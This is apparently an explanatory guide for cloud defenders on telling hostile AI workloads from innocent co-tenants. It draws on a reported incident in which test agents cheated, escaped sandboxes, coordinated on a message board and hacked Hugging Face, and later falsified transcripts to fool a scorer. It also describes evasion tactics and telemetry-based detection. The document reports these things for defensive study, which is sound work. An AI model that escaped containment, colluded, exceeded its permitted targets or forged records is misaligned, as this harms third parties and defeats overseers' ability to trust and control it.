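# How to tell hostile AI workloads from benign co-tenants before striking

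## What hostile AI workloads are and why they are hard to separate from their neighbours

A workload is a program or group of programs that runs on computers for one purpose, such as hosting a shop's website or processing a hospital's bills overnight. A hostile AI workload is one that an AI system uses to attack others, or to keep itself running against the wishes of those entitled to stop it. The definition covers a criminal group's hacking software as well as a system that no human directs any longer. Like much else on the internet, such a workload tends to run on computers that many strangers share. A defender has to establish which programs, accounts and machines belong to it before stopping it.

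The AI in a hostile workload is normally an agent, which is a model of the kind behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. People disagree about whether an agent can really "go rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did what their training had taught them to do, in a badly secured test environment. The disagreement matters to a defender mainly because, if a company or a person is still in charge of the agents, a phone call may end the attack without disrupting anyone else's programs.

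### How strangers come to share a computer

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own halls full of computers (servers) and rent out their capacity by the hour or the second. A customer, or tenant, can open an account online with a payment card and start machines within minutes, without speaking to anybody. The provider pools its hardware, so another customer's programs may well run on the same server, which makes the two customers co-tenants. They know nothing of each other, and the provider can move either one's programs to different hardware as demand changes.

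Two techniques keep co-tenants apart. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer. A control program called the hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A container is lighter because it packages only a program and the files it needs, and shares the operating system of the machine it runs on with the other containers there. Containers can also run inside a virtual machine. For example, a software firm can rent one virtual machine and run fifty containers on it, one for each of its customers, and the cloud provider has no record of those customers.

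These partitions protect the tenants' privacy and limit what the provider can learn. From outside a virtual machine, the provider can measure processor time, memory and the volume of data going in and out. Such measurements, which a computer or network reports about its own activity, are called telemetry. The provider does not ordinarily inspect what the programs inside are computing.

Network addresses are also a poor guide to identity. Data sent over the internet carries its sender's numerical address, but addresses of the older and still common type, IPv4, are scarce, so internet companies put many subscribers behind each one. Virtual private networks and other relays also put many users behind one address. Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, wrote in an October 2025 engineering post, *One IP address, many users*, that partly for these reasons a single IPv4 address may stand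 for hundreds or even thousands of users. Blocking such an address cuts off all of them, and Cloudflare warns that the harm falls especially on users in developing regions.

That leaves the account, the provider's record linking a name and a means of payment to a set of running machines. It also holds access keys, long strings of characters that programs present in place of a password. The record's reliability depends on the checks behind it. For a small customer, these do little more than confirm that the card works, while a larger firm may also have to supply a company registration or tax number. Once the account exists, the provider's systems treat anyone who presents a valid key as the customer.

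### Where the model runs and where its actions land

An attack by an AI agent takes place on several companies' machines at once. The model needs specialised processors and a lot of storage. The files of a large openly published model take up hundreds of gigabytes, whereas WannaCry, the malware that spread around the world in 2017, took up less than four megabytes. Smuggling a model that large into a victim's network and running it there unnoticed is difficult, so the model usually stays in a data centre, while a small program on the victim's machine, called an implant, carries out commands and sends back what it finds. A rented server between the two often runs the agent's control software, and there may also be a chain of relays to hide the route.

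Suppose an AI agent is stealing records from a hospital. The hospital's technicians may notice an odd program on a server, exchanging data with a virtual machine at a cloud provider. The provider's staff, if they look, see a paying customer with modest traffic. The virtual machine sends requests to an AI company's model, and those requests look like questions about database administration. Each of the three organisations has some of the evidence, but none has enough to justify much action on its own.

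The effects of a strike, meaning any action that stops, disables or destroys a workload, also depend on its target. Deleting the implant protects one server, but the agent can still install another implant. Shutting down the computers that run the model would stop the agent's reasoning, but it would also cut off service to every other customer whose requests those computers handle.

Compressed models of about four gigabytes already fit on a laptop, though they are much less capable than larger ones. If models of that size become good enough at hacking, an agent could reason and act on the same hijacked machine. An attacker who runs an openly published model on rented hardware also avoids the AI company, which is otherwise the only party able to read the agent's instructions.

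### How a hostile workload blends in

The simplest disguise is an ordinary account. A hostile AI, or the person behind it, can pay for one or use keys stolen from a legitimate customer. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, told Gulf News that either the AI pays for its own computing or the people paying don't know it is there, and that in both cases nobody shuts it down. A stolen account is harder for a defender to deal with because the victim still uses it for real business, which would stop too if the account were suspended.

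The work itself may also look legitimate. Many companies run AI agents around the clock and rent processors in sudden bursts, and some pay security testers to probe their networks with the same tools attackers use. These are benign look-alikes, meaning legitimate workloads whose observable behaviour resembles that of a hostile one. A hostile workload can increase the resemblance by limiting its processor use, running only when the machine is normally busy, or hiding inside a job that already runs every night.

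The operator can also divide the work among dozens or hundreds of accounts at several providers, so that the activity in any one account may be unremarkable. If providers close some accounts every week, the operator can replace them with new or stolen ones. A provider that examines only its own customers finds a handful of slightly odd accounts with no visible connection.

Computing power limits all this. John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* in September 2026 that AI agents would have to obtain advanced chips, which are in short supply, and Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas thinks the same shortage holds criminals back. The need for chips helps the defender, since a workload that needs thousands of processors is hard to split into inconspicuous parts. It also means that an ambitious hostile AI has to run in large data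 centres full of paying customers, because that is where the chips are.

### Four measures of error

No sign is unique to hostile AI, so defenders have to rely on tests that are sometimes wrong. A test can be a simple rule about processor use or a trained program that scores every account. Either kind flags some workloads and lets the rest pass, and judging it requires four numbers. The counts below are invented for illustration.

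| | Flagged | Let pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile workloads | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign workloads | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All workloads | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of hostile workloads that the test flags, which in the table is 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of benign workloads that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1 per cent. The base rate is the share of all workloads that are hostile, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged workloads that are hostile, here 90 out of 189, or about 48 per cent.

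A defender who struck everything this test flagged would hit more innocent tenants than hostile ones, even though the test does well on the first two figures, which vendors like to quote. Precision is the figure that matters to the co-tenants, and it falls further as hostile workloads become rarer.

People who ignore the base rate make the same mistake without any software. In November 2026, a run of outages struck Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the bank JPMorgan Chase, among others. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's belief that a superintelligent AI could be responsible, although he also said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network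 capacity at Microsoft. Ordinary faults are common, so an alarming event is more likely to be one of them than its timing suggests.

### The range of possible strikes

What a false alarm costs depends on what the defender does about it. The available strikes run roughly as follows, from the mildest to the most destructive:

1. Slowing a workload down by rationing its processor time or network capacity.
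2. Stopping one running program, or cancelling one access key.
3. Suspending an account, and with it everything the tenant runs there.
4. Blocking a network address, which cuts off everybody behind it.
5. Deleting hostile software from hijacked machines that belong to third parties.
6. Disconnecting a group of servers, or a whole data centre, from the network.
7. Cutting a site's electricity or cooling.
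8. Releasing software that spreads from machine to machine in pursuit of the hostile AI.
9. Shutting down large parts of the internet.
10. Destroying hardware by physical attack or by electromagnetic pulse.

A provider can reverse the first few measures within minutes if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. For the later ones, the defender needs to know less and less about which workload is hostile, so they also harm other people.

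Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three extreme options for countering an AI that is spreading across the world and that officials have already judged to be an imminent, catastrophic danger. One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the resulting pulse burns out electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at more than three quarters of peak strength. Even then, buildings might shield many of the computers, while the power grid could fail. Another option is to shut down the internet's shared systems for routing or for looking up names. This might slow the AI's spread, but it would also disrupt essential services, and someone would still have to find and remove the existing copies of the AI by other means.

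The third option is to use other software against the rogue AI, and Vermeer considers two forms of it. One, hunter/killer AI, would seek out the rogue AI on the systems it had entered and remove it. It would need advanced hacking abilities to establish itself on new systems, and enough capability to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adaptable opponent with large computing resources of its own. It would also have to stay under human control or share human aims. Vermeer doubts that it could be both capable enough and safe, since the restraints that kept it obedient might make it lose. However, he notes that its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to find computing power wherever it could.

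Vermeer credits the idea of "digital vermin" to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processor time on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would need the same hacking abilities and would have to modify themselves quickly enough to compete. Ideally they would also contain a kill switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue AI might discover and use it.

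He calls both tools speculative. Most of the technical requirements for digital vermin cannot yet be worked out, neither tool is certain to beat a sophisticated opponent, and either could escape control and become a second problem. He still thinks they are more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown.

Neither list of requirements includes the ability to tell the rogue AI from other software. Vermeer offers the lists as minimums, so the omission doesn't imply that the ability is unnecessary, and a hunter that eradicates one particular program presumably has some way to recognise it. But recognition is the hard part on a shared machine. A hunter with the precision in the table above would delete more benign programs than hostile ones on every network it reached. Digital vermin would not even try to tell them apart, so they would take computing resources from a hospital's software on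 an infested server as well as from the rogue AI.

### Why identification comes first

The worry is older than the present generation of AI. *Environments for killing AIs* (2013), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which a group of AIs agree to limit how fast they improve themselves and one of them cheats. Killing the cheat would be hard, because it could scatter encrypted copies of itself through file-sharing networks, leave small programs on hacked computers to reassemble it later, or pay an unsuspecting person to keep a disc and run it on a set date. Noticing that it had cheated would be even harder, because an AI can make its own code unreadable, run in pieces on machines whose number and location nobody else knows, and may be able to compute on data that stay encrypted throughout.

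The post's argument about killing rogue AIs now holds only partly, because the largest models are too big to spread as easily as a pirated film. Its argument about catching them has held up better. The post proposes reversing the burden of proof and treating any AI as rogue unless it provably keeps itself open to monitoring. That might work among a few known AIs, but in a public cloud, where tenants have lawful reasons to encrypt their work and hide it from the provider, the rule would turn many innocent customers into targets.

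Officials who rehearsed such a crisis faced the same difficulty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise, "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. About fifty players, including serving and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, they learned that an unknown culprit had launched a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, they heard that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

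Attribution, or establishing which operator, account or AI system is responsible for an activity, was a key need because players favoured incompatible responses to different attackers. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help quickly to lock down networks. They also wanted to know whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional. To strike back at the AI, they considered measures ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but were unsure how best to carry out any of them.

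The players looked for steps that would be right whoever was to blame, and one they named was isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues list this among the "no-regret" options, but that label is easier to justify for a government than for the other tenants, who would lose their services because of a suspicion. The exercise is also not evidence that anyone could have supplied the attribution the players asked for, since the organisers announced the answer in the second turn. The players recognised that the government would depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour.

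Those owners and operators first have to choose whether a strike should hit an agent, an account, a machine or an address, because that choice determines how fine-grained the evidence must be. They can then look for that evidence in processors, running programs and network traffic, and try to trace scattered activity to one operator across accounts and providers. Next they look for innocent explanations, and for workloads that need protection even if a hostile AI has got into them. Finally, they can decide how sure they need to be, confirm the target, and act in steps small enough to catch a mistake while it can still be undone.

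## Choosing what to strike: the agent, the account, the machine or the address

A defender can strike a hostile AI only through something it runs on or uses, for example by ending a process, cancelling a login session or an access key, suspending an account, switching off a machine, blocking a network address or closing a site. The thing a strike hits is its unit of action. Innocent people use most of these things too, so the choice of unit decides who gets hurt. The best-documented example is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents behind it worked from computers and accounts whose owners had nothing to do with them.

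### Where the attack ran

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents with hopeless tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another on an improvised message board and got out onto the internet. Some guessed that Hugging Face held material about the test and broke in to look for it.

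The agents first needed a base outside OpenAI, and they found one in an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had put online. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the application compiled and ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login. The agents took full control inside that customer's container and launched the rest of the attack from there. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised and that no other customer's workload was affected. Because the application normally ran strangers' code, the agents' code would probably not have looked unusual there.

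At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 workers, the programs that open uploaded datasets and prepare them for display. They also gained administrator rights on at least one of the machines running those workers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from a timeline Hugging Face later published, which lists about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to contain hacking challenges and their solutions.

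The agents used ordinary public websites for command and control, which means sending instructions to attacking programs and collecting their results, rather than contacting the workers directly. A small program on each hijacked worker checked a public dataset on Hugging Face every five seconds for new commands and uploaded its results there. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, adds that the agents also used sites for sharing snippets of text and more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service that records web requests for debugging. They never set up a server of their own. In an update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents had also entered four accounts on four outside services, using one as a relay and another to store data.

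### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had the first chance to stop this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted its staff that something was probing the research network for open connections. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal software store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the store offline, responders found that someone had gained administrator rights over it. They took the store down, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

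Their commands first ran on a Hugging Face worker at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs during the attack, but according to noze nobody put them together in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to earlier that week, so it probably fell on Monday 13 July or just before. On the 13th the company cut the agents off and contacted Modal to have them locked out of the launchpad. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day, 46 hours after the first command ran on a worker. Modal seems to have learned of the problem when Hugging Face contacted it. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's technology chief publicly confirmed the customer's part on 28 July.

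Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own machines without knowing who was behind it. On 16 July it still could not say which model the attacker had used. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders traced an alert about odd activity in its systems to ExploitGym, and five and a half hours later they began stopping the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face access keys among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys, and its own investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down every workload using that family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

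Attribution therefore came a week after Hugging Face had contained the attack. Hugging Face could disconnect its own workers without knowing whose agents they were, but nobody could stop the agents at their source until OpenAI recognised them as its own. A canary might have shortened the wait. This is a distinctive signal left where an agent will read it, so that the company serving the model can later find it in its logs. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, and during that week Hugging Face couldn't rule out that such a model was responsible.

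### What each strike would have hit

The table gives one example from the attack for each unit of action. Most of these strikes never happened, so the last column is based on how such services normally work.

| Unit of action | What striking it would have stopped | Who else the strike would have hit |
|---|---|---|
| Process: one agent's run at OpenAI | That agent. Its discoveries would have stayed on the message board | Nobody outside OpenAI |
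| Session or access key: a stolen Hugging Face key | Every agent using the key, until they switched to another | The key's owner, whose own programs would have failed until they had a new one |
| Account: the Modal customer's | The launchpad | The customer, and the users of anything else it ran on Modal |
| Machine: one Hugging Face worker | The agents' commands on that worker, but not on the other 40 | People waiting for that worker to prepare their datasets |
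| Network address: the launchpad's | Requests through the launchpad, until the agents found another relay | Any other Modal customers whose traffic left from the same address |
| Site: the data centre where the agents ran | Every agent there, but not the programs they had left on Hugging Face's workers | Everyone else with work in the building |

Ending individual agents would have achieved less than one might expect, judging by what happened when a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine its records. They could not establish why the agents had stopped, but they found that all eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation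 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The number of recovered actions fell by about half, from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on the 12th, though some of that fall may have come from the agents' failure to find anything useful. The remaining agents still got into Hugging Face's private network and copied source code.

On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in the shared software store and used them to regain administrator rights. A defender who had only stopped the original agents would have left those keys in place.

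Blocking the agents' true source addresses also helped push their traffic onto strangers' machines, which made it harder to recognise and the next block more harmful. When the agents first tried to reach Hugging Face from OpenAI's servers, the site blocked some of them as bots. The launchpad was useful to them partly because it got around such blocks, and some also looked for relays that would pass for home internet connections.

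A defender can also choose too large a target. Axios called Modal the second company that OpenAI's agents had hacked, but Modal insists that the agents never got beyond one customer's container. A defender who acted on Axios's description might have cut off all of Modal and every business that rents computers there. Even wiping only the container would have required its owner's consent or some legal authority, such as the court orders under which officials have removed malware from private machines. It might also have destroyed evidence, because Hugging Face built its timeline largely from logs that it recovered from the launchpad while stopping the attack.

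The easiest strikes to justify were against things the agents had made for themselves. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six groups of containers that its models had created, none of which had an innocent user. They also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI could strike less selectively by ending the whole test, because the many uninvolved agents this stopped were all its own. Hugging Face and Modal could not have acted on that scale without interrupting their customers' work.

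### Using the message board and joining the attack

If OpenAI had wanted to stop only the guilty agents, the obvious list to work from would have been the users of the message board where they had planned the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Striking every agent that had used the board would have hit about 500 that had not joined, or 42 per cent of those struck. Its precision, as defined in the previous section, would have been 58 per cent. Ending the whole test was far less precise, because no more than 3.5 per cent of the agents attacked Hugging Face, even if OpenAI launched only 20,000, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" allows.

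The figure of 42 per cent applies to a defender who works from the full list of the board's past users, for instance to cancel their keys. For a strike on active users only, the result would have depended heavily on timing. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in, leaving at most about 50 that did not. Many of the other 450 or so abstainers had probably finished running before the attack began. A strike on active users on the afternoon of 11 July would therefore have hit few agents that were not attacking, while one on 9 July would have hit only agents that had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

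The 500 agents were not entirely innocent either, since most of what agents shared on the board was advice on cheating on the test. If they had been stopped by mistake, OpenAI would have lost some test results, which it could have produced again. On a commercial service, though, 500 agents that read the same message board might belong to 500 different customers.

At least one agent saw what was going on and refused to take part. In its recorded reasoning, it noted that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and concluded that it should stay away. Others refused only certain actions. One kept using stolen keys but held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from the launchpad. None of them alerted a human, so their outward behavior would not have distinguished them from the other agents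 in time. The evidence of the first agent's refusal was in its reasoning, which only OpenAI could read.

The number of agents was unclear to Hugging Face. Its timeline describes the intruder as a single agent, although about 700 took part. A victim that sees only commands arriving through the same few channels cannot choose to strike one agent and spare another.

Names on the board were unreliable as well. Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody intended. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but only 19 had published a signing key by the end of that day. In mid-August, about a month after the attack, OpenAI gave the investigators a much fuller set of transcripts, which finally let them match almost any message to its author.

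The transcripts had flaws too. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent, agents had falsified some of the commands or results. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The investigators could not exclude subtler forgeries, and their search missed at least one known case. A defender who relies on an agent's own record to judge it hostile should check that record against another source, such as the logs of the machine it attacked. Those logs can also mislead. According to noze, a plain search of Hugging Face's logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the traffic.

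There was also too much material for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the three investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. These agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the attackers, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators noticed no lies from them but were not confident they would have caught one. The counts of 1,200 and 700 are therefore good estimates, and a defender working during an attack would have had less time to check them.

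### Four kinds of agent that can look alike

An agent that makes thousands of requests, probes a network or copies files to an outside account may be hostile. It may also be a benign agent that has malfunctioned or been hijacked, or part of an authorised security test. Each calls for a different strike. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises two cases from the security company Mandiant that illustrate the difference.

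The hijacked agent was a company's internal assistant for managing software code. Mandiant's testers persuaded it that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it a key to an outside code repository that they controlled. The assistant then copied confidential code there. The repository was on GitHub, which the company had approved as a destination, so the address would not have revealed the theft. The defender should cancel the outside key and pause the assistant until someone has removed the false instructions. Deleting the assistant would cost the company a useful tool, and the attacker could still try the next one.

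In the other case, an accounting agent with no attacker behind it got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive requests in less than an hour. It ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions. Someone watching only the traffic might have taken it for a stolen account or a deliberate attempt to overload a service. Stopping that one process, or capping its spending, would have been enough. Suspending the whole account would have interrupted still more of the company's business.

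Authorised tests are the hardest to separate from attacks, because testers deliberately behave like attackers. OpenAI's responders faced this problem on 27 June, when they traced the network probing to an official evaluation and let it run. They were right about the source, but permission to run a hacking test covers particular targets, and the agents were already going beyond theirs. Asking whether the test's rules allowed the probing would have been more useful than asking whether it came from a test. Mandiant's assistant shows that an attacker can also claim to have authorisation.

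Safety filters can also mistake a victim for an attacker. When Hugging Face's responders sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available files, and ran it on its own computers. A provider that suspended accounts based on such a filter would have cut off the victim during the emergency.

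### Whether to call the agents rogue

News reports quickly settled on the word "rogue" for what had happened. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributes the idea to OpenAI, but in the statement the article quotes, chief executive Sam Altman mentions only a "significant security incident". OpenAI later described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, objects to the label "rogue" altogether and wants to separate what the models did from what the system around them permitted. This is close to Misra's view that the agents were behaving as trained.

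Considerable evidence supports the objection. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the test would be scored, which suggests that they were still trying to pass it. They rarely seemed to be hiding from people. However, their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and many noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Some also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, which is hard to describe as pursuing an assigned task. The evidence supports calling the agents disobedient, but there is much weaker evidence that they had ambitions beyond the test and the group that had formed around it.

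A defender can act before this dispute is settled. The agents were attacking other people's computers, which makes them a hostile workload whatever the reason. The dispute matters mainly for deciding whom to call first and who should answer for the damage. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion, and compares the case with the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its maker's control.

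## Evidence from processors and running programs

A cloud provider that suspects a tenant can begin with the usage records it already keeps for billing and for managing its machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a proposal for involving providers in AI regulation, argues that providers could probably use such records to tell whether a customer is training an AI model or running a finished one. It is much harder to show that the customer is hostile.

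### Who can measure what

Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Without opening a customer's files, a provider can collect a GPU's own readings of its power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory use and data flow in and out, and can measure the traffic between chips. A tenant can see more detail, but only on its own machines.

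| Who | Evidence within reach | Evidence out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Power, processor and memory use, traffic between chips and running time, for every tenant | Normally, what the programs inside a tenant's virtual machines are computing |
| Tenant | Every program, connection, setting and log on its own machines | Other tenants' machines |
| Outside inspector | Power or electric current, if the owner allows a meter | Individual programs and accounts |
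| Distant victim of an attack | The traffic that reaches it | Everything on the attacker's machines |

Whoever controls the software that reads a GPU's counters could falsify the readings. This is a minor worry for a provider watching a tenant, because the provider controls the layer beneath the tenant's programs. But it is a serious problem for an inspector watching a data centre's owner, so several research groups have turned to sensors outside the computer. Most of these groups want to verify treaties that would limit AI training, and their results apply only partly to finding hostile tenants.

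### How readings become a label

The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built one from 1,404 recorded runs of known programs on nine types of GPU. It works in five steps:

1. Software reads nine of the GPU's counters once a second.
2. It cuts the readings into short windows, for example of 30 seconds.
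3. For each window it calculates summary figures, called features. They include the average power, how much the power varies, and whether the pattern repeats at regular intervals.
4. A "random forest" of 400 decision trees takes these features. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to them, and the combined result is a probability that the GPU is training a model.
5. If the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the software flags the GPU.

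An inspector looking for secret training would set a low threshold for flagging workloads and accept more false alarms, while a provider would set a higher one to spare its customers. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate overall, but only 43 to 87 per cent accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the work that was not training, which would mean about 300 false alarms on 10,000 GPUs doing such work. It also transferred poorly between some types of chip, with accuracy often falling below 50 per cent when it was trained on consumer GPUs and tested on data-centre ones.

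A classifier can assign more than two labels if it has examples of each. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) first separated AI from other work, then separated training from inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one GPU and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. The classifier's labels were correct 97 per cent of the time, even for models that were not in its training data.

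When labelled examples of forbidden work are hard to get, a monitor can record what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one GPU whose declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. His monitor caught all 188 test episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but at that rate a thousand GPUs would produce more than a hundred an hour.

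The recordings also have to be complete. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the GPU's idle time. An innocent tenant that began a new kind of work could set off a similar alarm. With a different gap in the recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so its operator would have had no reason to doubt it. Kimpson exposed the fault by running known training workloads. The faulty monitor flagged 0.17 per cent of this training, while the working one flagged all of it.

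### Why training stands out

Training repeats three steps. The model makes a prediction in the forward pass, the computer works out how each of the model's internal numbers should change to improve it in the backward pass, and then the computer updates those numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as many calculations as the forward pass. Inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp found the update especially easy to recognise because memory speed limits it and the GPU's power draw briefly drops.

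In a large training run, many GPUs calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the whole building's power draw can rise and fall about once a second. Inference lacks this steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier measurements from cloud data centres, where the synchronised peaks of training left only about 3 per cent of power capacity to spare, compared with 21 per cent for inference.

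Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a data centre's power meter. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, checking a data centre every five minutes would produce almost three false alarms a day if no training was taking place. When they combined the evidence from a full day, only three of 2,000 simulated days without training produced an alarm. They have not yet tested the method on a real data centre.

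A regular rhythm can have causes other than training a model. Kimpson and colleagues list benign ones, including software that sends requests on a schedule, repetitive calculations unrelated to AI, and large batches of inference such as bulk tests of a model. A company that processes a million documents overnight with a finished model might look as if it were training a new one. A GPU's power management can also produce a slow pulse.

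Traffic between chips can also help distinguish training from inference, because the results GPUs exchange during training take up far more capacity than the text sent in and out during inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting this traffic as well as measuring it. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside, sufficient for text but not for joining a large training run. A provider could use such a limit to prevent a hostile AI from training a much larger successor, even before identifying the hostile tenant. Chatbots could keep running, but the limit would also stop every honest customer's large training run.

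### The same calculation for a different purpose

A hostile agent that is hacking, planning or writing messages is doing inference. Suppose two customers run the same model on the same type of GPU, one to find security flaws in its own website and the other to find them in a hospital's. For each word of the answer, the GPU performs the same kinds of calculation in the same order, on different numbers. If the two texts are similar in length, the power draw, memory use and running time are also similar. Because these readings don't depend on the purpose of the work, a classifier cannot learn to recognise that purpose from them, however many examples it has.

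Coarse readings can fail to separate different calculations. *Detecting fraudulent activity in a cloud using privacy-friendly data aggregates* (2014) describes an attempt to distinguish Bitcoin mining from Litecoin mining using summary data on cloud use. The two currencies rely on different algorithms, but their usage patterns were almost identical, and the author had to treat them as one. Workloads that load the chip in very different ways are easier to tell apart. In *Minos* (2026), a language model produced power spikes throughout its run, whereas a scientific program left the GPU nearly idle between occasional bursts.

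*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether providers' data could show that an inference workload involves malicious cyberactivity. The 2026 experiments don't answer it, because their only labels were training, inference and other work. Finer measurements can reveal more, and Gargiulo and Kulp mention research in which people reconstructed a user's text from the record of which parts of a model were active. But a provider that did this to every tenant to find one hostile agent would be spying on all the others, since it amounts to reading their data.

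Telemetry is more useful for spotting changes in an account's activity. If an account that has hosted a small shop for years starts running a large language model on fifty GPUs, someone may have stolen its access keys, but the readings would be the same if the owner had launched a new product. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends comparing a customer's measured use with what the customer has declared, and asking for an explanation, as banks do with odd transactions. The evidence justifies asking for an explanation much better than it justifies suspending the account.

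### Detecting cryptocurrency mining

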